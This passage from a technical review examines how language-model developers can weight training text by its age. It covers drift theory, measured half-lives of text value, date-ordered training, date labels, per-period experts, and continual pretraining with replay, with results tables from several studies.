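Reducing the weight of old text leaves less text to learn from, while keeping it means learning partly from the past. A simple model shows where the balance lies. Suppose a learner estimates some quantity from the n most recent documents, and the quantity changes by δ from one document to the next, always in the same direction. The random error from having too little data is c/√n, where c measures how noisy the documents are. The documents are on average n/2 steps old, so the error from drift is δn/2. The total is

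E(n) = c/√n + δn/2

Its slope is −c/(2n^(3/2)) + δ/2. The error is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives n^(3/2) = c/δ, or

n = (c/δ)^(2/3)

For example, consider a learner that estimates how likely a new tutorial is to use a new function name. This is a yes-or-no question, so c is 0.5 when the probability is near one half. If the probability changes by 0.0005 with each tutorial, the best window is 1,000^(2/3), or 100 tutorials. The random error is then 0.05 and the drift error 0.025, for a total of 0.075. If the probability changes a thousand times more slowly, the best window is 10,000 tutorials, a hundred times as long, and the total error is 0.0075.

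The formula suggests that a developer doesn't need a precise half-life. In the fast-changing case, halving the window to 50 tutorials raises the total error by only 11%, and doubling it to 200 raises it by 14%. But using the 100-tutorial window in the slow-changing case would raise the error from its minimum of 0.0075 to 0.05, a nearly sevenfold increase. It may therefore be enough to sort domains into a few broad groups, such as fast, slow and durable, as long as a durable domain like mathematics isn't given the rate for a fast one like software.

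It also suggests that the best window grows more slowly than the half-life, in proportion to its two-thirds power. If engineering principles drift 15 times as slowly as software notes, but the two are otherwise alike, the window for the principles should be about 6 times as long, because 15^(2/3) is 6.1. Setting the weights in proportion to measured half-lives would exaggerate the difference between the domains.

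The amount of text matters too. If a subject produces m documents a year and drifts by D a year, the best window in years is

T = (c / (D√m))^(2/3)

Eight times as many documents a year would halve the window. A year or two of text may be enough for a subject that is written about often, but even a century of text may not be enough for a rare beetle.

This is a simplified version of an established result. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) summarizes earlier theory for a learner that sorts examples into two classes. The error has a random part of order √(ν/r) and a drift part of order rΔ, where r is the number of recent examples used, ν measures the complexity of the rules the learner can choose from, and Δ is the maximum drift per step. The best r is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3), which is the formula above with c = √ν and δ = Δ. Long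 showed in 1998 that a learner can reach an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), which is the best possible in general.

Web text violates some of the theory's assumptions. The theory requires independent examples, but websites copy each other. The simple model also assumes steady drift, but a team can change coaches overnight. A language model's error may not fall as 1/√n. If it fell as n^(−0.3), for example, drift a thousand times slower would justify a window about 200 times as long. The theory also treats each quantity separately, but a language model can learn grammar from an old match report and use it in a new one, which probably makes old text more valuable than the formula implies.

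The drift rate is usually unknown, so Mazzetto and Upfal designed a method that doesn't need it. The method starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window until the results from the latest r examples and the latest 2r differ by more than random error could explain. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies the same kind of trade-off to estimating the probabilities of separate outcomes, which is closer to predicting the next token. A developer could imitate the doubling method by training small models on the last one, two, four and eight years of text from a domain, though its mathematical guarantee would not apply.

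### Half-lives measured from training text

Citation records and dated facts are weak evidence of how useful old text is for training. In *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021) measured this directly with posts from the discussion site Reddit. They trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 on 100 megabytes of posts from one period and tested it on later posts. They found how much text from the later period would have produced the same loss. If 50 megabytes were enough, the old text had kept half of its predictive value.

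| Reddit forum | Half-life of predictive value, years |
|---|---|
| History | 169 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Movies | 27 |
| Food | 14 |
| Technology | 13 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The half-lives of the slowest and fastest of these forums differ sixtyfold, which is much stronger evidence for setting half-lives by domain than citation half-lives provide. The 169-year figure for history only means that the team saw almost no decay, because Reddit has existed only since 2005, too short a time to observe a half-life that long. These half-lives measure changes in topics and wording as well as changes in facts.

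An exponential curve fitted the overall decline best, but the decline was not always smooth. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value in 2015 and were least useful in February 2016, as the US presidential election approached. The value of hockey posts rose and fell with the season. A decay function based only on age would not capture either pattern.

The half-lives may also be too long for a modern corpus, which is far larger than 100 megabytes. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, Hestness and colleagues, 2022) proves, for a simplified learner, that even an unlimited supply of old data is worth only a limited amount of current data. Old data therefore loses a larger share of its value when there is more of it. The likely reason is that a model with little text is still learning basic English, which old posts teach well, but once it has a lot of text it has mostly details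 left to learn, and those change. The paper concludes that the discount has to depend on the size of the dataset as well as its age.

Another limitation is that both papers compare old and new text as substitutes. A developer who already has the new text needs to know how much the old text adds to it, which could be higher or lower than an estimate based on the half-lives. A second account of this week's news adds little to the first, while an old page may cover something that no new page mentions.

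### Tests of recent against older training text

Thomas and colleagues tested a simple form of recency weighting in pretraining. For each of several cutoff years, they trained one model on FineWeb text from all years up to the cutoff and another on text from only the last five years before it. They repeated this with five combinations of training settings and measured perplexity on the following year's text from three sources. The five-year models usually did better on FineWeb and on PubMed, a database of medical research, but there was no clear difference on arXiv.

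The test favoured recent text in two ways. Each model processed only about 8.2 billion tokens, far fewer than five years of FineWeb contains, so the window did not cause a shortage of data. Perplexity on next year's text also doesn't measure whether a model has lost knowledge found mainly on older pages. Even so, the window did not clearly help on arXiv, which suggests that using one window for all domains would be a mistake. Thomas and colleagues cite TiC-LM, a benchmark for updating models that also tested exponentially weighted replay, as further evidence that the best balance of old and new text differs by domain.

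They then briefly continued pretraining each of these models on PubMed or arXiv text from a single year. Five-year-old text always did worse than text from the current year. The most recent year was always best for PubMed, but for arXiv it was best in only 12 of 18 cases. Each model received just 1.6 million tokens of this text, about 0.02% of what it had processed in pretraining, so it may have learned more about current topics and style than about new facts.

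Scores on recent text were a good guide to which training data to use. Comparing models on the latest year of text from the domain identified the better of two pretraining windows in 97% of cases. With five-year-old test text from FineWeb, this fell to 51%, about chance, but the age of the test text made little difference for PubMed and arXiv. For continued pretraining on arXiv, choosing the year of training text that gave the best current score cut the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 87%. A developer could therefore try several half-lives for each domain and choose among them by testing on recent text.

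Recent data gave the clearest benefit in fine-tuning on records of software vulnerabilities. Thomas and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to name the type of weakness behind a vulnerability from its description. They assumed experts could label only a fixed number of examples, and drew those examples either from all earlier years or from the latest year alone. The recent examples gave higher average accuracy on the next year's records for all four test years and all five limits on the number of examples, by 2.63 percentage points on average.

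Longpre and colleagues also found that the age of the data matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In their larger model, each year of mismatch with the test data lowered scores by an average of 2.8 points when the mismatch was in the fine-tuning data and 0.4 points when it was in the pretraining data. Pretraining on recent text would therefore probably bring a smaller gain than the one on vulnerability records. That gain also comes from a comparison between equal numbers of examples. A developer who already has labels for every year would have to discard the older ones to train on only the latest year, and the benefit could disappear.

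### What model builders do about age

One published series of models combines exponential decay with fixed shares. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a small model for each year from 2011 to 2022 using only text available by the end of that year. They wanted models with no knowledge of later events, so that researchers could test forecasting methods on the past. For every model, 60% of the training tokens came from news and 40% from Wikipedia.

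Drinkall and colleagues drew news articles from the previous five years, sampling an article a years old with probability proportional to e^(−a/5). This gives a half-life of about 3.5 years, and the oldest articles in the window have 37% of the weight of the newest. For Wikipedia, they took each article as it stood at the end of the year and sampled at random, without weighting by age, but always included the 10,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider most important. They did not train a version without the decay for news, so their results do not show whether it helped.

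Training recipes for larger open models usually repeat documents according to their quality. The *Olmo 3* recipe repeats better documents more often, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does the same, with a repeat rate for each of twenty quality tiers. A developer could set repeat rates for age bands in the same way, or for each combination of age and quality.

Some of these rules may favour old text by accident. *K2-V2* (2025) gives more weight to web documents that have more copies in the crawl, up to ten times the normal weight for those with over a thousand duplicates. It uses the number of copies as a rough sign of quality, but older pages have had more time to be copied, so the rule probably works against recent text.

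Adding new crawls does not necessarily make the whole mixture more recent. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) added three Common Crawl snapshots from 2025, but it also used a language model to rephrase good but not top-rated pages from 110 snapshots going back to 2013, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. A rephrased page from 2013 may have 2025 wording and 2013 facts, so a decay function should use the date of the original. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes switching to an updated corpus partway through pretraining to use newly available data and better processing, not to give recent documents more weight.

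No published experiment appears to have pretrained a language model with a separate half-life for each domain and compared it with a single half-life or a uniform shuffle. The case for separate half-lives therefore rests on the theory of drift, the Reddit measurements and the different results for FineWeb, PubMed and arXiv. A direct test would need to use the same domain shares and token budget for every model. It would also need to include questions about durable knowledge, because a model could do best on next year's text even after losing facts that appear only on old pages.

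## Training in date order and marking text with its date

A developer can give every year the same number of tokens and still favour recent text by training on the oldest text first and the newest last. Later training partly overwrites what earlier training taught, so the order acts as a weight. Alternatively, the developer can mark each document with the date it was written, so that the model doesn't learn outdated and current statements as conflicting claims about the same time.

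### Why the last text counts most

In a simplified picture of training, each batch of text moves a parameter θ a small fraction α of the way towards the value x that suits that batch:

θ(new) = (1 − α) × θ(old) + α × x

After k more batches, the first batch's share of the result is α(1 − α)^k, which decays exponentially with a half-life of about 0.69/α batches. Shuffling spreads each year's text throughout training, so years with equal numbers of tokens have about equal weight. In date order, the oldest batches come first, so a batch's weight decays with the age of its text.

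The training settings determine how fast the direct effect of an adjustment to the model's parameters fades. AdamW, a widely used method for making these adjustments, multiplies each parameter by 1 − ηλ at every step before adding the new adjustment. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the adjustments, and λ is the weight decay. Fabre and colleagues trained a date-ordered model with a peak η of 0.001 and a λ of 0.025, so the direct effect of an adjustment halved about every 27,700 steps. Each year of text took 75,000 steps, which left only 15% of the direct effect after another year's text.

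A model forgets much more slowly than that, because later text repeats much of what earlier text contained. But later text doesn't repeat a lemma that appears only on a single old page, so training in date order risks losing the same knowledge as weighting by a short half-life with no minimum weight.

Putting the newest text at the very end of training does not always work best. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured how well finished models retained batches from different points in training. Placing the best data where retention was highest gave better results than placing it at the very end. This is partly because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so the final examples change the model only slightly. The recipe in *Puro-2B* (2026) addresses this by finishing at a constant learning rate and averaging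 the last few saved versions of the model.

The learning-rate schedule can even reverse the benefit. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), increasing the share of carefully selected text over the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate fell gradually throughout. All three of these experiments concerned the quality of the text rather than its date, but new text placed last would face the same problem.

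### Date order against shuffling

Fabre and colleagues, at the research lab Kyutai, trained two models with 6 billion parameters each, one on text in date order and the other on shuffled text. Both models processed 2.5 trillion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text in 24 European languages. The ordered model trained on the crawls from 2018 to 2025 in sequence, with about 315 billion tokens for each year. The team saved a version of it after each year's data and finished each one with 30,000 steps at a falling learning rate.

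To find out which years' facts the models recalled most accurately, the team built the KairosQA test from 17 million dated Wikidata facts. They kept only facts that had changed repeatedly, then kept the fifth of the remaining subjects with the most Wikipedia page views. Choosing popular subjects made it less likely that a model would answer wrongly because the subject was missing from its training data. This left 7,167 combinations of subject and relation, such as the Hornets and "head coach". Language models helped write the questions and find errors, and people checked the corrections. About three quarters of the questions concern sports teams, coaches and awards.

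Each question names a year, and the wrong choices are mostly answers that were correct in neighbouring years. Borrego and Lee both coached the Hornets, for example, and the model has to identify which of them had the job in 2024. The model's choice is the answer it gives the highest probability per character. With four choices, guessing scores about 25%.

The shuffled model did best on questions about 2015 and 2020 but scored almost at chance on questions about 2024, even though its training data ran to 2024. Versions saved at different points in its training showed nearly the same pattern, so more text of the same kind did not help. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts dominate because successive crawls repeat them. The ordered versions did best on the year just before their training data ended.

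On standard tests of language understanding and common knowledge, the shuffled model led for the first half of training, but the ordered model caught up in the final third, so date order did not reduce general ability by the end. However, these tests contain few obscure facts, and KairosQA covers only popular subjects whose facts change, so neither would detect the loss of a lemma or an insect description found only in the 2018 crawl.

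The table gives the final ordered model's accuracy on KairosQA, in percent, for questions about each year. The last two columns give the results of two attempts to recover older knowledge by averaging the parameters of the yearly versions.

| Year in the question | Final ordered model | Average, weight doubling each year | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| 2019 | 33.2 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
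| 2020 | 32.4 | 31.7 | 26.9 |
| 2021 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| 2022 | 35.2 | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| 2023 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 24.4 |
| 2024 | 38.6 | 33.5 | 24.6 |
| 2025 | 38.3 | 29.6 | 23.7 |

The final model's accuracy was 32.4% for 2020 and 38.3% for 2025. Since guessing gives about 25%, its margin over chance was nearly twice as large for 2025. Contrary to the simplified picture, accuracy did not fall steadily with age. It was slightly higher for 2018 than for 2020, perhaps because later crawls contain many pages about earlier years.

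Averaging made the model less accurate for every year, including the oldest. Even when the 2025 version had half of the total weight, accuracy for 2025 fell by almost nine percentage points. With equal weights, accuracy for 2021 onwards was no better than guessing. Averaging two versions that give different coaches evidently doesn't preserve both answers.

The team also tried replay, training the model on half 2025 text and half 2020 text for the last 30,000 steps. This slightly improved multiple-choice accuracy on older facts but lowered it for 2021–2025, and it did not help the model answer questions about older facts without being given choices. The 2020 text may have been a poor choice because the team had filtered it for educational content, which probably contains few team line-ups.

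The comparison is flawed because the shuffled model's data covered only 2020–2024, while the ordered model had an extra year in which people wrote about the events of 2024. That extra year could explain part of the ordered model's advantage on 2024, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The ordered version whose data stopped at the end of 2024 did best on 2023, while the shuffled model's accuracy declined across the years from 2020 onward. The shuffled model also had more text from each shared year, about 500 billion tokens on average compared with 315 billion.

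Fabre and colleagues argue that the extra text from 2018 and 2019 gave the ordered model no advantage, because older crawls are of lower quality. As evidence, they report that finishing the 2021 version on text from 2024 instead of 2021 raised its general score from 71.7% to 73.2%. This result supports a difference in quality between 2021 and 2024, but provides little evidence about text from 2018. A cleaner experiment would shuffle exactly the pages that the ordered model used.

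### How order affects the cost of later updates

Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, held the text fixed by using invented biographies. In their smallest experiment, 25,000 people each had 1,000 records dated from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays and birthplaces never changed, while a typical person changed university three times and employer ten times. Some versions of the text included the year and others did not. The models had between 110 million and 682 million parameters.

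The ordered models were accurate about the period they had just trained on and poor on the rest, while the shuffled models were accurate about every year. Order alone can therefore favour recent facts. The ordered models forgot much more than the Kyutai model did, probably because each invented record gives only the values for its own year, whereas real web pages from 2025 still mention who coached a team in 2018.

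Zhao and Zhu then taught each model new facts, such as a person's new employer, and counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one. Models trained in date order needed 27–58% fewer steps than those trained on shuffled text. For the largest models trained on text not marked with dates, the median was 49 steps in date order and 118 after shuffling.

They explain the difference with a formula for the number of steps, N:

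N ≈ D / (η × A × ‖g₀‖₁)

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, η is the learning rate, and A is a constant estimated from the data. The last term, ‖g₀‖₁, is the sum of the sizes of the initial gradients, which measure how strongly small changes in the parameters would affect the new answer's probability. Closing the gap takes more steps when it is larger and fewer when the gradients are larger.

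In the largest undated models, the ordered model's gap was 1.10 times the shuffled model's, and its gradients were 2.40 times as large. The formula therefore predicts 46% as many steps (1.10/2.40), and the actual figure was 42%. The formula is less accurate for the smallest models trained with dates, where it predicts about 51% and the actual figure was 73%. Across all the models, predicted and observed steps correlated at 0.91.

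If the result holds for large models, training in date order could make a model more current at the start and reduce the training needed to keep it up to date. But the 49 steps changed only one fact in a small model, and a real update involves millions of pages.

Later training may not remove the effects of order. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model on six sets of data in turn and found that its internal activity indicated how recently it had encountered each set. This signal remained after 30 passes over all six sets mixed together. This doesn't mean the model can use the signal to tell which of two answers is current.

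### Telling the model when a text was written

Training in date order and recency weighting both reduce the influence of old statements. Date labels instead let the model associate each statement with its period. In the earlier example, five pages from 2019 name Borrego as the Hornets' coach and one page from 2024 names Lee. Without dates, the best prediction a model can learn from these six pages is Borrego with probability 5/6 and Lee with probability 1/6, and weighting the pages by age changes only these probabilities.

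With the year at the beginning of each page, the model can learn two separate predictions:

P(Borrego | Hornets coach, 2019) = 1 and P(Lee | Hornets coach, 2024) = 1

Both answers keep their full weight, and neither is wrong. The model's average uncertainty about the name is 0.65 bits without the year and zero with it. Real text would leave some uncertainty even with the year, since a page from 2024 may also discuss a former coach.

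*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* introduced this method for the T5 language model in 2021, placing a short prefix such as "year: 2014" before the text. It compared three setups, using a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018: one model trained on all the articles with prefixes, one trained on the same articles without them, and a separate model for each of the nine years. The table gives F1 scores for questions about changing facts. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, with a maximum of 100.

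| Approach | Total parameters | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 0.7 billion | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Separate model for each year | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Date prefix | 0.7 billion | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix gave the best scores, but the gains were small. When asked who chaired the US Federal Reserve in 2019, the model without dates gave Janet Yellen, who had left in 2018, while the model with prefixes correctly gave Jerome Powell. No model predicted changes that happened after its training data ended. The better score for 2019–2020 came from facts that had stayed the same.

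The benefit of this method seems to depend on model size. The prefix did not improve the smallest T5 model, with 110 million parameters, but it raised the overall score of the largest, with 11 billion, from 28.4 to 30.5. A model that separates the years has more to memorize, because it has to store a list of coaches rather than one name.

The prefix also helped the model learn which facts are likely to change. As the year in a question moved from 2019 towards 2029, the model's confidence in the 2018 answer fell faster for facts that had changed before. A labelled model may therefore learn something like a separate half-life for each kind of fact, without a developer setting it. Labels also reduced the training needed for later updates. After 10,000 steps on an equal mixture of new and old articles, the model matched one retrained from scratch for 300,000 steps.

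A publication date only approximates when a statement was true, since an article may discuss the past or the future. Still, fewer than 4% of sentences in the news collection mentioned a year from 2010 to 2018, so the prefix gave most sentences their only explicit date. Web pages are harder to label because the crawl date may be years too late. If a 2019 page naming Borrego as coach were labeled 2026, the model would learn that he is the coach in 2026, and giving the page a low weight would not correct the label.

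Models can rely heavily on wrong dates. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) swapped the collection dates of two versions of a Wikipedia page without changing the text. Across five models, the share of exactly correct answers fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. The drop remained when the instructions told the models to ignore collection dates. The effect was largest when the swapped dates were close to the date in the question, and much smaller when they were distant. The date labels were in the prompt rather than the training data.

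A date label is also less useful when a person asks about "the coach" without giving a year. The model then needs some way to connect the question with the present, such as an instruction in the prompt to use its latest knowledge.

### Combining order and labels

Strict date order can make date labels almost useless during training. In Zhao and Zhu's ordered text, two consecutive records of the same person had the same values about 99% of the time, so the model could predict the next value without the year. After shuffling, the values matched only about 20% of the time.

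The value of a label is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty:

R = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y)

Within a short stretch of training, if the person and attribute were already known, knowing the year reduced uncertainty about the answer by at most 0.01 bits per record in date order and 0.69 bits after shuffling. The models trained in date order still processed the year, but it had little effect on their answers, so they did badly on questions about earlier years.

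Zhao and Zhu's solution was to shuffle the labelled records from before 2021 and put the later ones in date order, with labels on only half of them. Of the arrangements they compared, only this one made the model accurate both about past years when a question named a year and about the latest facts when it did not. It needed 16–44% fewer update steps than shuffling the same records completely, and updates caused 5–57% less forgetting.

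The same arrangement worked for invented software tools with 25 versions each, a case closer to the `torch.lstsq` problem. When a question did not name a version, the model gave the latest answer 98% of the time, compared with 26% after complete shuffling. Both models were almost perfect on older versions when the question named one. This suggests that a developer could keep old manuals at full weight if their version numbers are reliable.

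In a test using 5,324 real facts from KairosQA, Zhao and Zhu continued the pretraining of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on recent answers in date order, shuffled historical answers with dates, and ordinary web text. Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on the latest answers and from 40% to 99% on past years. The training text used the same kinds of questions as the test, so training on ordinary web pages would probably produce much lower scores. For KairosQA facts missing from the training text, the model wrongly answered about a quarter of the past-year questions it had previously got right.

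### A separate expert for each period

Instead of asking one model to keep the years apart, a developer can train several models on different periods and combine their predictions. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models, called experts, on separate two-year slices of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a question about a particular year, their system excludes every expert trained on later text and takes a weighted average of the others:

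P(next token) = Σ w(k) × P(next token according to expert k)

The weights w(k) add up to 1. One version makes them equal, while others use a small network to set them based on the text of the question. Adding an expert for 2025–2026 would leave the earlier experts unchanged, so they would lose nothing they had learned.

This alone does not prevent outdated answers. All the experts contribute to an answer about the present, so the older ones can outvote the newest. Suppose three experts, from oldest to newest, give Borrego probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and give Lee 0, 0 and 0.6. With equal weights, Borrego wins by 0.43 to 0.20. If each expert instead has twice the weight of the one before it, Lee wins by 0.34 to 0.31. A developer could set a different half-life for each domain this way and change it after training.

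Faro and colleagues tested the system on 10,063 questions with past, future and irrelevant answers among the choices. The system reduced errors involving knowledge from the future by up to 15%. But its average accuracy on eight general tests was 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model of the same design trained on all 100 billion tokens. Each expert had only 9–25 billion tokens from which to learn grammar and everything else the periods share. The slices were also based on crawl dates, so even the newest expert learned from many old pages.

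### What strict date limits cost

Point-in-time models, like the *Time Machine GPT* series described earlier, train only on text available by a certain date. They provide evidence about how much a model's general ability depends on recent text.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) accepts that date limits necessarily make a model less capable. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, argue that earlier date-limited models were less capable mainly because they were small. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of FineWeb in date order and saved a version for each year from 2013 to 2024. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the 2024 version and models without date limits.

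| Model | Average of seven tests | Everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | School science (ARC-Easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time, 4 billion parameters | 58.1 | 72.2 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 58.5 | 62.0 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 69.2 | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 66.1 | 76.0 | 72.1 |

Kelly and colleagues describe the performance lost to date limits as "very little", but their model scored 11 points below a Gemma model of the same size and slightly below one a quarter of its size. The gap is especially large in school science, although the subject hardly changes from year to year. The models also differ in their data and training methods, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with dates.

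In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison by training twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. After further training to follow instructions, average scores on seven general tests ranged only from 39.4% for the 2013 model to 41.8% for the 2024 model. These averages understate the difference on some tests because they include MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects on which all the models scored around chance. On HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible ending to an everyday description, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.6%. HellaSwag's answers seldom go out of date, so better or longer pages in recent crawls could account for the rise.

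## Updating a trained model without losing what it knew

A developer can continue training in date order after releasing a model by training it on each new crawl, which takes far less compute than starting from scratch. Developers usually protect against forgetting with replay, which means training on some of the old text again. Some of that text is out of date, so replay can also make an update less useful.

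### The update procedure

The developer starts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's parameters, and trains it in rounds. Each round has a budget of B tokens. New text gets a share α of the budget, and replay gets the remaining 1 − α. If each round adds one month of text and the developer replays all earlier months equally, then in round t

tokens from the new month = αB

tokens from each earlier month = (1 − α)B / (t − 1)

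Setting α to 1 means no replay, and setting it to 1/t gives every month so far the same number of tokens. In this scheme, replay displaces new text. A developer can instead keep all the new text and add replay to it, but replaying one old token for every new one doubles the compute needed for the round.

The choice of checkpoint affects how quickly the model learns. Zhao and Zhu's models trained on data in date order replaced facts in fewer steps than their models trained on shuffled data.

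The learning rate is harder to choose. A model that continues at the low rate from the end of pretraining learns new text slowly. Raising the rate speeds up learning but overwrites more of what the model knew. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested this on a model with 405 million parameters. They first trained it on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, then on either 300 billion tokens from SlimPajama, another mostly English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Continuing at the final pretraining rate of 0.00003 caused the least forgetting. Returning to about the original peak of 0.0003 and lowering the rate again gave the best results on the new text.

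Developers can also avoid the jump by starting from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell. Some plan for this with an "infinite" schedule, which holds the rate constant across updates and lowers it only to finish a version for release. In an image-recognition test without replay, *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) found that such a schedule preserved more accuracy on the earlier dataset than repeatedly raising and lowering the rate.

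### How much a little replay helps

Ibrahim and colleagues also varied the share of replay while keeping the total number of tokens fixed. The table gives the final loss on the old and new text. Before the update, the loss on the Pile was 2.17.

| Replay share | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
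| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Retrained on both collections | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

A replay share of just 1% removed two thirds of the forgetting in the English case and about half in the German one, with almost no harm to learning the new text. Further increases helped less and less. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the replay share has an exponential effect on the part of the loss caused by changing datasets, which fits this pattern.

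*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared replay with spending the same compute on a larger model. The models learned several languages in sequence, with 100 billion tokens per language. Making replay 25% of every batch was a better use of compute than adding parameters, but adding parameters was better than raising replay from 25% to 50%.

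These experiments give only limited guidance for keeping a model current. Learning German doesn't make any English page false, but when a model trained on text up to 2019 learns about 2024, some of the pages available for replay are out of date.

### Ten years of monthly updates

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of updating models over time. The team, from Apple and the University of Washington, divided 2.9 trillion tokens of English Common Crawl text into 114 monthly crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They made more than 150 training runs with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

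In the longest runs, a 3-billion-parameter model first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. It then went through 113 updates of about 2.9 billion tokens each, bringing the total to 440 billion. For comparison, the team trained seven models from scratch with cutoffs roughly two years apart, using 1.16 trillion tokens in all.

The team tested about one saved version a year on held-out text from past, current and future months. Each score is the model's loss minus that of the last retrained model, whose data ran to July 2024, so a negative score means the model did better than that one. In the table, "falling learning rate" means the peak rate was lower in each successive round.

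| Method | Past months | Current month | Future months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| No replay, falling learning rate | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Equal tokens from every month (α = 1/t) | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new text, half replay, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

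Without replay, the updated model did very well on the current month, but its perplexity on past months was about 8.5% higher than that of the retrained models. When half the training data was replayed from earlier months and the learning rate was lowered over time, the updated model practically matched the retrained models on past months and beat them on current and future ones, with 2.6 times less compute. The retrained models did worse on the current month partly because each was used until the next was ready, up to two years later.

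Training on an equal number of tokens from every month preserved performance on old text well, but left very little room for new text. By the last round, the newest month received only about 26 million tokens.

How much compute updating saves depends on how many models the developer would otherwise have retrained. The last retrained model used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated model had used by then. When Li and colleagues limited the updated model to 220 billion tokens in total, half replay with a falling learning rate scored 0.025 on past months and 0.055 on the current one, worse than the retrained series on both. A developer who has no model yet and needs only one is therefore better off training it from scratch, but one who already has a good model can add a month of text with a small fraction of the compute that retraining takes.

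The updated model also matches the retrained model less closely on general tests than on web text loss. It averaged 49.3% on 22 general tests, compared with 50.6% for the last retrained model. Part of the gap may be because the updated model started with so much text from 2013.

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce forgetting without replay by penalizing certain changes to the model. Elastic weight consolidation, which slows changes to parameters that matter most for older text, lowered the past-month score from 0.082 to 0.055. Learning without forgetting, which penalizes changes in the model's predictions, made no difference.

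The best peak learning rate for the updates was 0.0001, a thirtieth of the rate used in the initial training. Ibrahim and colleagues instead recommend returning to roughly the original peak, probably because their updates contained hundreds of billions of tokens, so they needed to raise the rate only once or twice. Raising it sharply 113 times does more damage. In the shorter runs, a peak of 0.001 gave scores of 0.197 on past months and 0.083 on the current one, compared with 0.072 and 0.027 at 0.0001 (lower is better).

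A short trial can be misleading about forgetting. Over the first ten rounds, when forgetting had hardly begun to accumulate, a learning rate of 0.0001 appeared slightly better on past months than 0.00003 (0.002 against 0.004, where lower is better). Over the full series, the higher rate was worse (0.072 against 0.060).

### Where replay helps and where it hurts

A good average on web text can hide large differences between subjects. Li and colleagues tested their models on accepted answers from a mathematics question-and-answer site and from Stack Overflow, its programming counterpart, and on successive editions of the manuals for two software libraries, NumPy and PyTorch. The table gives the scores on current material for the longest runs, without the falling learning rate.

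| Subject | No replay | Half replay | Equal tokens from every month | Retraining every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| NumPy | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |

Giving every month equal tokens lowered perplexity by about 5% in mathematics but raised it by about 13% for PyTorch, compared with no replay. It also made the model worse on older PyTorch manuals, where the score (lower is better) rose from −0.020 to 0.106. Outdated facts can't be the whole explanation, because those manuals describe the old versions. PyTorch first appeared in 2016, so replaying crawls from before then used up tokens without teaching the model anything about it.

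Setting weights by broad domain can work poorly for NumPy. Like PyTorch, NumPy is a software library, so a developer who gave all code a short half-life would replay little of the older text about it. But Li and colleagues found that material on NumPy was most prominent in early crawls. Without replay, the model improved on NumPy until 2016 and then gradually got worse.

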